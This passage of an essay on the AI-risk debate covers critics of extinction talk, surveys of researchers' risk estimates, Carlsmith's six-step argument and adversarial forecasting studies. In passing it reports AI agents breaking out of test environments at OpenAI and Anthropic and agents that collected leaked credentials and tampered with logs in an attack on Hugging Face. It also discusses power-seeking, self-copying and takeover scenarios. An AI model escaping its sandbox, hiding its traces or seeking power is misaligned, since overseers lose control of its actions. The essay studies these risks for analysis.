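O'Sullivan says that present harms get a fraction of the resources that go to hypothetical ones, but he gives no figures. Even good figures wouldn't show how much funding present harms lose to hypothetical ones. If a donor spends $100 million on preventing extinction, and would otherwise have put $10 million of it into research on fairness, then fairness research has lost $10 million. Many donors who fund extinction prevention are effective altruists, who also give heavily to global health, so they might otherwise have spent most of the money on causes such as malaria nets.

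Talk of extinction has therefore probably taken some attention from present harms in legislatures, at least in autumn 2026, though nobody has shown that it has taken much. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing racist text from training data might reduce bias but do nothing to prevent extinction.

#### Which deserves more?

The remaining premise is that present harms deserve attention more than future risks do. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* was headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* replies with a rule from risk management that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

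The dispute is mostly about the size of the risk. If the chance of extinction is one in a billion, the expected toll is eight deaths, and the people of Detroit plainly come first. If the chance is 5%, the expected toll is 400 million. The distraction argument therefore won't persuade anyone who thinks the danger is real, and those who think it is fantasy don't need persuading.

Critics can argue that a city that jails an innocent person has wronged them and owes them a remedy, however likely or unlikely extinction is. They are right, and that is a reason to help Williams and Woodruff, but it doesn't require anyone to stop talking about extinction.

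### Working on both

Safety researchers usually answer that society can address both present harms and future risks. Brauner and Chan made this argument in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023), a few months after the one-sentence statement on extinction. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) had already called it a mistake to see the two sets of problems as disconnected, and held that researchers on either side have good reasons to take the other's work seriously. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes ways existing systems could make a later catastrophe more likely. For instance, a country whose citizens can't agree on basic facts would cope badly with a pandemic or an escaped AI system.

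The two camps have had trouble acting on this. Häggström (2024) recalls that when Scott Aaronson started work at OpenAI, he discovered that the AI ethics and AI safety communities "despise each other". Häggström finds more truth in this than he would like. In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) suggested that people who want AI to benefit society should unite against those who build it for the intellectual thrill, but eight years later they have not done so.

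Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, propose an "incompletely theorized agreement" rather than full unity. In such an agreement, an idea borrowed from constitutional law, people settle on a rule while still disagreeing about the reasons for it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was reached this way. The approach makes sense when the theoretical dispute won't end soon and the practical problem is urgent. Stix and Maas suggest four areas for it: norms for publishing research that people could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and surveillance or manipulation of citizens.

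Their most important warning is about vagueness. A joint demand that "developers should be responsible" would hide the disagreement between the two camps and commit nobody to anything. A certification scheme with named tests would be better. For example, the two camps could campaign for a law that gives outside auditors access to every large model, protects employees who talk to the auditors, and requires tests for both racial differences in error rates and attempts by the model to escape.

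Both sides would have to compromise. Bender and Hanna want people to stop talking in terms of p(doom) altogether, so the text couldn't mention superintelligence. Yudkowsky would have to support a measure that he thinks won't save anyone. The alliance might also break up over the next law, as Stix and Maas expect some such agreements to do. For example, if safety researchers asked for licences that only the richest companies could obtain, critics of corporate power would have good reason to leave.

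### Are these systems only predicting text?

Many present-harm critics dismiss the risk of extinction because of what they think a language model is. In the paper that led to Gebru's departure from Google, Bender and Gebru called such models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together by probability without understanding them. Sinha calls a language model a "text-prediction engine" with no concept of truth, and says it performs exactly the same operation whether it states a fact or invents one.

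This is partly right as a description of how the models work. A model still produces its answer one piece of text at a time, but developers no longer train models only to continue human writing. They also reward a model when its program runs or its answer proves correct, which pushes it towards what works rather than what a person would probably have written.

The claim has failed as a description of what these systems can do. Judging by everything mathematicians had written, the most plausible next paper on the Riemann hypothesis was another partial result, but Claude helped to produce a proof. Sinha himself reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face collected leaked credentials and tampered with logs. His point about the single operation doesn't support the claim either. An accountant who adds up a column correctly and one who makes a mistake also follow the same procedure, and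 what matters is how often they make mistakes and whether someone checks. Watters insisted in a late November talk that AI still doesn't work as advertised, but she also said in that talk that she mostly doesn't keep up with it.

A good deal of the critics' case never relied on this claim.

| What critics say | If AI is more than a text predictor |
|---|---|
| Face-recognition software gets innocent people arrested | Unaffected |
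| Words like "rogue" hide the people responsible | Unaffected |
| Chatbots state falsehoods as confidently as facts | Still true where nobody can check cheaply |
| A few companies shouldn't decide everyone's future | Stronger |
| Extinction by AI is a fantasy | Loses its main support |

Bender and Hanna usefully advise asking exactly what someone is automating. They distinguish between automating decisions about people, classification, recommendation, transcription or translation, and the generation of text or images. If an AI system proved the Riemann hypothesis, that would not be evidence that software can pick the best job applicant. Better software also won't resolve every complaint. A face-recognition system that never made a mistake would not have misidentified Williams, but it would let the police identify everybody at a demonstration.

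Sinha is also right about the word "rogue", since people at OpenAI decided how to build the test environment that failed. Some critics conclude that if every AI disaster needs a human failing, society can work on those failings and ignore the possibility of machines taking over. Swoboda and colleagues reply that somebody has to study takeovers to learn which failings would matter.

Critics who give up the claim that language models only predict text can still doubt that catastrophe is likely, but they will have to use an argument from LeCun or from Narayanan and Kapoor. Dismissing the idea as science fiction is harder now than it was in 2024, when Bender and Hanna finished their book.

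### What engineers and philosophers miss

The critics believe that people affected by AI, and the social scientists who study them, know things that engineers and philosophers don't. In the University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, the bioethicist Nancy Jecker points out that most people in the technology industry needn't worry that a biased program will refuse them a job, a loan or parole, so they are slow to think of such failures. Watters quotes the historian David Noble, who argues more harshly that engineers learn to anticipate what the powerful want because they couldn't practise engineering otherwise.

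Williams is an example of what Jecker means. The detectives had a database of 49 million photos, and Williams was the one who thought to hold the picture up to his face. Like the Cumbrian sheep farmers, he knew something about the case that the specialists had overlooked. But he couldn't have said how often the software fails with Black faces, because that takes measurements like Gebru and Joy Buolamwini's. Being wrongfully arrested or having a career in sociology doesn't help anyone judge whether AI agents will be controllable in 2029.

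O'Sullivan argues on political grounds that the public should have a say over AI. People don't need to understand backpropagation, he says, to decide whether predictive policing should exist, just as they can debate transport policy without understanding engines. He would give citizens' assemblies real power over such questions. Hoes and Gilardi's participants, who rated immediate harms as the more likely ones, would probably set an agenda he'd approve of. They might be wrong about the risk of extinction, though, and by his principle a well-informed assembly would be free to worry about it.

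Jecker's point about standpoint also applies to the critics. Most of the well-known ones are academics or writers, who don't have a handheld device timing their bathroom breaks, as a warehouse worker might. If the critics are right, panels should include warehouse workers as well as professors who write about warehouses.

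## Reading surveys and probability estimates

Surveys of thousands of AI researchers have found that only about 3% name existential risk as their greatest worry, and that the typical researcher puts the chance of extinction or something similar at 5%. Both figures are accurate, but someone who thinks talk of extinction is overblown can cite the first, and someone who is afraid can answer with the second.

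The 5% comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which collected forecasts in autumn 2023 from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals. The 3% comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a University College London (UCL) survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in summer 2024.

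Two newer surveys covered smaller groups. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk polled attendees, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers publicly. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament described earlier, put questions about catastrophe to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of AI scientists, economists, company staff and policy specialists. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results.

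Before comparing survey results or probability estimates, a reader should find out whom the researchers asked, what outcome and deadline they specified, and how they worded the question.

| Survey | Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | 2,778 authors of AI papers | AI causes extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Median probability 5% |
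| O’Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | 4,260 AI researchers, 3,718 of whom answered this question | Whatever worries them most about AI | None | About 3% of people name existential risk |
| Summit survey, February 2026 | 59 leaders in AI safety and existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | Median probability 25%, mean 34% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | Experts on the LEAP panel | AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills over 10% of humanity | 2100 | Median probability 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

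The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, so a few very high answers hardly change it, but they do raise the mean. If five people answer 1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is 15.4%. The answers from Grace and colleagues' respondents were spread out in a similar way, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Campaigners can therefore report either 5% or 16% as the researchers' estimate, using the same survey.

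### Why 3% and 5% don't conflict

The 3% is the share of people who named existential risk as their greatest worry, and the 5% is a median estimate of its probability. If 100 researchers all think there is a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, but all name misinformation as their greatest worry because it is already happening, the share naming existential risk is zero and the median probability is 5%. If instead three researchers are certain of extinction and name it as their greatest worry, while the other 97 give it no chance, the share is 3% and the median is zero.

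The 3% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* lists all the categories. "Existential risk" has 3.4% of the answers, but "alignment and control" has another 4.0%, "advanced AI" 2.0%, "safety" 1.6% and "disempowerment" 1.0%. One of the answers under "disempowerment" is about humans eventually losing power to AI systems, which Grace and colleagues' question would have covered. Together the five categories cover at most 12% of the answers, since one answer could have up to three labels. But the largest category, "malicious use", has 10.6%, and merging it with "misuse" would give up to 20.5%, so these researchers did worry more about what people would do with AI than about losing control of it.

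O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. The survey answers don't establish this, because a researcher could expect superintelligence within ten years and still worry most about which company will own it. The answers are also older than the publication date suggests. The researchers gave them two years before AI agents broke out of test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic.

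### Who answered, and who didn't

The summit survey is the easiest to misuse. People mostly work on existential risk because they already think it is large, so a median of 25% among them is weak evidence of what other AI researchers think. The survey is still useful for learning what this group believes, and its members disagree a lot, with answers from 5% to 95%.

The problem with the two large surveys is that most of the people invited did not respond. About 15% of those invited to Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey took part. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% for their UCL survey, but AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the 2023 survey by the group that ran it, puts the UCL rate at 4%. Of the 99,516 people invited to the UCL survey, the higher rate counts the 7,595 who started it, and the lower rate counts the 4,260 included in the analysis.

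A low response rate doesn't bias a survey if the people who don't respond hold similar views to those who do. AI Impacts tried hard to avoid a skewed sample by paying respondents and describing the topic in its invitation only as the future of AI progress, so that people who dismiss extinction wouldn't be put off. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of superhuman AI also gave a median estimate of 5%, which is good evidence that the result didn't come from oversampling people who were already interested in the topic and worried about it.

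It is weaker evidence about people who stayed away because they disapproved. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that these might be 10% of non-respondents, but thinks this unlikely and says the effect on the results would be small even then. But the effect could be larger. Of every 100 people invited, 15 answered and 85 didn't, so 10% of non-respondents would be eight or nine people. If they had all answered close to zero, the median would have been roughly the third-lowest of the 15 real answers, which is below 5% and probably nearer 1%. This is a worst case built on a poll of 12 people, two of whom gave such reasons, so it doesn't show that the 5% is wrong, only that a fairly small boycott could matter.

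### What counts as a catastrophe, and by when

The LEAP experts' answers depended heavily on the deadline and on the pace of AI progress they were told to assume. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks. These are the median expert's probabilities that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

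| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The highest figure is 125 times the lowest, and the same experts gave both. Someone who thinks the two scenarios are equally likely, and otherwise agrees with the median expert, would put the risk by 2100 at 6%. Conditional forecasts let readers apply their own view of the condition. Anyone convinced by the events of autumn 2026 that progress is rapid can use the right-hand column without waiting for a new survey.

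Estimates for a smaller disaster are much higher. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, compared with 35% among the public. So one newspaper could truthfully report that experts expect an AI disaster, and another that they consider an AI catastrophe unlikely.

Grace and colleagues' 5% and LEAP's 10% are estimates for different outcomes, so the gap between them doesn't show that experts became more worried between 2023 and 2026. If AI systems took power permanently but killed hardly anyone, that would count as disempowerment in the 2023 survey but not as a catastrophe under LEAP's definition. An accident that killed a billion people, after which everyone else recovered, would count only under LEAP's definition.

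The summit's question didn't mention AI. One respondent was thinking mainly of nuclear war and the collapse of civilisation. Another put the chance of extinction itself below 10% and was more concerned about permanent disempowerment, which they said might not even make the future bad. Quoting the 25% as the chance that AI will kill everybody therefore misstates both the cause and the outcome.

### The quarrel over wording

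Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines will one day be better than people at every task, which not every researcher believes. He thought almost any answers to such questions could be used to support an alarming conclusion, and doubted that most respondents were analysing the risk carefully.

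The complaint about the assumption is correct, but it applies to a question about the long-run effects of such machines, where the median for "extremely bad" outcomes was 5%. The questions that asked directly about extinction or disempowerment didn't include the assumption, and two of the three versions also had a median of 5%.

Dietterich's doubt about careful analysis is harder to answer, and Grace and colleagues largely concede it. They write that their respondents are experts in AI but, as far as they know, have no unusual skill at forecasting. Katja Grace defends the survey on the grounds that it matters whether most researchers think the risk is a real concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. AI Impacts recalls that people used to claim nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and even poor forecasts are enough to refute that. This is a good reason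 to run the survey, but it doesn't justify treating the 5% estimate as a measurement of the risk.

The surveys themselves contain good evidence that wording moves answers. Grace and colleagues gave randomly chosen groups different versions of the same question:

- One group, asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by "future AI advances", gave a median of 5%. Another group, asked about the same outcome caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI, gave 10%. But losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction, so it can't be the likelier of the two.
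- Asked when machines would outperform people at every task, respondents' combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. When the question was about every occupation, it reached 50% in 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, yet the answers are 69 years apart.
- Some people had to name the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task, and their answers averaged out at 17 years away. Others had to give probabilities for fixed years, and theirs came to 34.

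The most extreme case comes from a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute. College graduates who gave the risk of extinction from AI as a percentage had a median of 5%. When the researchers first showed people the odds of some rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million, a probability 750,000 times smaller.

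AI Impacts replies that nobody seems to have repeated this result, and that the lower answer isn't obviously better. It adds that researchers who have thought a lot about AI's effects give similar or slightly higher numbers than those who haven't, even though they have probably come across a few rare events by now. These are fair points about researchers, but the graduates most likely had no number in mind and took their cue from the question.

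Forecasters who design questions professionally can also misinterpret the answers. In 2025 the institute asked LEAP panellists what percentage of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) first reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the chance of rapid progress. The 23% was a predicted share of votes, which is different from a probability: an election forecaster can expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and be 95% sure the candidate will win. Readers objected, and the institute corrected its report.

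### Building a probability out of six claims

The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven answered the 2023 survey and later regretted it, partly because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has since joined Anthropic, had published a risk estimate that does specify a cause, AI systems that seek power, and covers the years to 2070. Carlsmith split the argument into six claims and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier claims were true.

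| Claim | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand their situation | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
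| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The match with the survey's 5% is probably a coincidence. Other people would fill in the table differently. Yann LeCun, for example, would presumably put the third claim far below 40%, since he expects engineers to build in guardrails that work. Someone who agrees with Carlsmith about the first two claims but gives each of the other four 95% gets an overall probability of 42%.

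Small changes to all six probabilities can greatly change the result. If all six claims are 90% likely, the product is 53%. At 75% each it is 18%, and at 60% each it is 5%. Hardly anyone can say whether a claim about the middle of the century deserves 60% or 75%, yet using 75% for all six more than triples the estimated risk.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has a more basic objection. He thinks splitting an argument into many steps almost automatically produces a low probability, and he calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At 50% for each stage, Trump's chance came to about 2%.

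The error came mostly from misjudging the conditional probabilities. A candidate who has passed four stages is clearly stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance of passing the fifth should be put well above 50%. Similarly, in a world where AI systems have already grabbed enough power to do enormous damage, people have evidently failed to control them several times, and are more likely to fail again than it seems today. That world is hard to imagine properly. People also hesitate to give any step a probability as high as 98%, and six steps at 85% each multiply to only 38%. Finally, a chain covers only one route to catastrophe, so any risk from other routes, such as AI helping people to build weapons, has to be added.

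Still, people are also bad at judging the whole story at once, which is the alternative to splitting it. They tend to find a detailed story more believable than a vague one, though each added detail makes it less likely. This may have happened in the 2023 survey, where the group asked about loss of control, a more specific danger, gave a higher median than the group asked about AI in general.

One way to check an estimate made by splitting disaster into steps is to split safety into steps too. Suppose humanity stays safe only if researchers find a way to align superintelligence, every leading company uses it, nobody steals and misuses a model, and the method keeps working as systems improve. If each has an 80% chance, the chance of safety is 41%, which leaves a 59% chance of disaster. Someone who gets a 5% chance of disaster from one list and 59% from the other doesn't yet have a stable opinion.

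Carlsmith later raised his estimate, and by May 2022 he put the risk at more than 10%. Changing two of the probabilities in his table would be enough to reach that level. Raising the first claim from 65% to 95%, which seems reasonable after the last few years, gives 7.5%. Raising the third from 40% to 60% as well gives 11%.

### When the forecasts met the Riemann hypothesis

Nobody can yet check forecasts for 2070 or 2100, but many of the people who make them have also made predictions about mathematics. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. According to Murphy and colleagues, a quarter of the experts gave more than 81% and another quarter less than 30%. The combined forecast of the researchers in the 2023 survey didn't reach 50% on problems of this kind until about 2050, 27 years after the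 survey.

AI first solved a Millennium Prize problem on 8 September 2026. OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents to show that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Claude at Anthropic, followed on 20 November. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it.

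A LEAP expert who gave the event a 60% chance of happening by 2040 thought it more likely than not, and it happened. The surprise was that it happened within about a year of the forecast. If the chance is the same every year for 15 years, 60% by 2040 works out at about 6% a year.

The same assumption lets us estimate how much the early date should raise anyone's trust in the bolder experts. A forecast of 81% by 2040 works out at 10.5% a year, and a forecast of 30% at 2.4%, so the early date favours the expert who said 81% over the one who said 30% by a bit more than 4 to 1. That evidence is about as strong as one good expert's endorsement in the earlier example, but someone who had strong reasons to prefer the cautious expert needn't drop them all.

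People much closer to the work were surprised as well. OpenAI had its model attempt all six open Millennium problems, and its researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any" (quoted in The Pioneer, *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem*, 2026). The journalist Kai Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis. LEAP's superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

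This one miss doesn't make the 10% a bad forecast, because things that good forecasters call 10% likely should happen one time in ten, and it takes many such cases to tell a good forecaster from a bad one. But it wasn't the only miss. In late 2025 the median LEAP expert predicted that AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that an OpenAI model scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That was only five problems out of 15, so the jump was less dramatic than it sounds. Still, together with the tournament's results, it gives readers reason to expect AI to gain abilities sooner than the LEAP panel predicts, at least where a computer can check the answer.

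Some of the surprise may have been about mathematics. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without any help from AI, and mathematicians are still working through it. If the proof holds up, the problem was closer to a solution than almost anyone thought, and forecasters who said 2050 had misjudged its difficulty as well as AI's abilities.

All of this bears on the forecasts of catastrophe only indirectly, through the steps they share. Faster progress is a reason to use LEAP's rapid column, where the risk by 2100 is 10% rather than 2%, and to assign a higher probability to Carlsmith's first claim. A proof about prime numbers is not evidence for or against his third claim, which is about whether AI systems will seek power that nobody meant them to have.

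Yudkowsky sees more in Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He wrote that this was the one mathematical result people had named in advance as the canary in the coal mine for dangerously advanced AI. The best-known example is in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, where an AI system that has to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing hardware. Bostrom meant this to illustrate how a harmless goal could go wrong, and he didn't say that any system able to find the proof would behave that way. Claude found one using ordinary data centres. Its proof shows that systems with this much mathematical ability have arrived early, which supports part of what Yudkowsky has been saying for years. He has also made claims about what such systems will do, and on those the proof is a single case, in which nothing terrible happened and people could still switch the model off.

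## Why informed people still disagree after long discussion

Two people whose estimates of AI risk differ by a factor of 100 may simply never have heard each other's best arguments. Some readers suspected this after the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, in which experts and superforecasters hardly persuaded each other. So in April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*).

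The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two subject experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. For eight weeks the two groups made forecasts, argued on an online forum and met in pairs on video calls, where each person had to summarise the other's view. They and the organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind about the main issue. Here the main issue was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

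The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small change came from the discussion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than they had expected.

The choice of participants made a big shift in opinion unlikely. The organisers picked people who disagreed strongly, and the sceptics had already kept their low estimates through a tournament that rewarded persuasive arguments. Open Philanthropy, the AI safety funder, paid for the study, and its staff recommended or approved the experts in the concerned group. Open Philanthropy shares that group's concern and presumably wanted the sceptics to change their minds, so its funding is no reason to doubt the finding that they didn't. But a study of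 22 hand-picked people can't show how sceptics in general would respond.

People also hold on to their beliefs in debates outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and about 41% said it was complicated.

### Did they understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the gap and found moderate evidence against the first, poor engagement. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Afterwards, all participants listed the best arguments on both sides, and each group's account of its opponents' arguments mostly matched what the opponents had written.

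Someone can repeat each of an opponent's arguments correctly and still miss how they fit together. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the concerned group's list began with the argument that many things have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics' version of that list left it out, an important omission that a commenter noticed under the institute's summary of the study. The sceptics thought of disaster as a long chain of unlikely steps, and seem not to have realised that their opponents thought of safety in the same way.

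The preparation was also lopsided. The organisers gave the sceptics essays on AI risk to read and held question sessions for them with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency, but the concerned group had no equivalent course in scepticism. The study is therefore better evidence about whether the case for worry persuades sceptics than about whether good sceptical arguments reassure people who are worried.

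### Why the best crux closes only 5% of the gap

The groups may have disagreed because they expected different things to happen soon. If so, news from the next few years should bring their views closer. The most promising question was whether the evaluator METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". The table shows one typical pair's answers, under the aliases the study gave them.

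| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

If evaluators find the abilities, Blake and Yael will disagree by more points than before, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. If they find nothing, Yael will relax a little. The pair's combined forecasts in the study give a 22.2% chance that evaluators find the abilities, so the expected gap is 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points. That is one point less than today's gap, a reduction of a little under 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, which gives a reduction of 5.35%.

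No single question could have closed much more of the gap, because someone who expects new evidence to raise their estimate should already have raised it. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1%, for example, can see at most a 10% chance of learning something that would raise the estimate to 1%, since 10% of 1% already accounts for the full 0.1%. Several surprises together might close more of the gap, but the organisers didn't ask about combinations.

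Some popular arguments had no bearing on the median person's forecast in either group. That forecast stayed the same whether or not AI would lift American economic growth to 4% a year, and whether or not the government would require developers to test models before release.

Both groups did care whether people like themselves changed their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. If the median superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk rose to 5% or more, the median sceptic's would rise to 1%. This is reasonable up to a point, since well-informed people who change their minds have probably learned something, but a group can stay wrong for a long time if all its members wait for one another to change their minds.

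### Agreement about the next thousand years

The groups disagreed less when the organisers asked about the longer term.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Year AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
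| AI has severe effects on humanity within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The median sceptic expected very capable AI this century, but thought people would remain in charge for 350 years after that. Some sceptics argued that AI would need physical as well as mental abilities to do great harm, and that many less common tasks would still require humans.

Unlike the study's main question, the last row covers a thousand years and counts outcomes short of extinction, such as the loss of half the population or average well-being below 4 out of 10. The second row includes disasters that leave survivors but keeps the deadline of 2100, and its gap is still 31 points. The longer period therefore probably explains a good part of the agreement, though the question about well-being may explain some of it too. Most research on forecasting skill covers predictions up to two years ahead, so a thousand-year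 forecast should be read as no more than a rough statement of outlook.

A sceptic who expects AI to take over in 2450 agrees with much of the concerned group's story but disagrees about when it will happen. That sceptic can reasonably leave most of the work of addressing the risk to later generations.

### Two histories

The fourth explanation was that the groups see the world differently in ways that go beyond AI. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out others, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. Both patterns are real, but the groups disagreed about which one AI would follow, and no forecasting question resolving by 2030 was likely to settle that.

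The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought this followed from their position, since anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while someone who predicts no break can point to history. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that this one had failed to persuade forecasters with excellent track records.

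That is a good reason for caution. But the superforecasters in the earlier tournament also relied on the historical record, and they underestimated AI's progress more than the experts did. Historical patterns have been a poor guide to how fast AI gains abilities, so it is unclear how well they predict what AI will do with those abilities.

### Does ignorance make people calm?

The sceptics in the collaboration were still not alarmed about AI risk after 80 hours of work. Most AI researchers have never done anything similar, and a survey published two years later suggests that this matters. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, two thirds of them academics, and found two clusters of beliefs.

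People in the "controllable tool" cluster tended to agree that future AI systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch off a system that behaves badly, and that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. People in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster tended to expect advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Many people don't fit either cluster. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least one in five must have agreed with both.

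In Field's survey, 21% of the experts said they knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Most of them therefore couldn't have explained a central step in the argument for catastrophe. Field's abstract overstates their unfamiliarity by saying that only 21% had heard of the idea.

Participants who knew AI safety terms worried more about AI risk. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we can always just turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it.

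Worry about AI risk could equally lead to familiarity with its concepts, since researchers who start to worry will read about the problem and pick up its terms. Or a researcher's job may explain both. About ten of the participants were safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through a Cambridge fellowship programme in which he was taking part. They had presumably acquired the worry and the terms together, and ten people with such distinctive views can account for much of a correlation in a sample this small. The correlation is also weak (−0.23). Familiarity with instrumental convergence explains only about 5% of the variation in how far participants thought others overstate the risks.

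Field's survey included a small test of whether ignorance explains the disagreement. Participants read either Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem or a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk, then rated the same statements again. Their answers barely changed. But five minutes of reading is a weak test, and only 87 people reached the last third of the survey. The collaboration gave its sceptics far more exposure to the arguments, with much the same result. Ignorance may well explain why some researchers have never taken the question seriously, but it can't explain much of the disagreement among those who have.

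Only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed took part. Researchers who find the subject silly were probably the least likely to respond, so the profession as a whole may know even less about these ideas than the sample did.

### A debate with a winner

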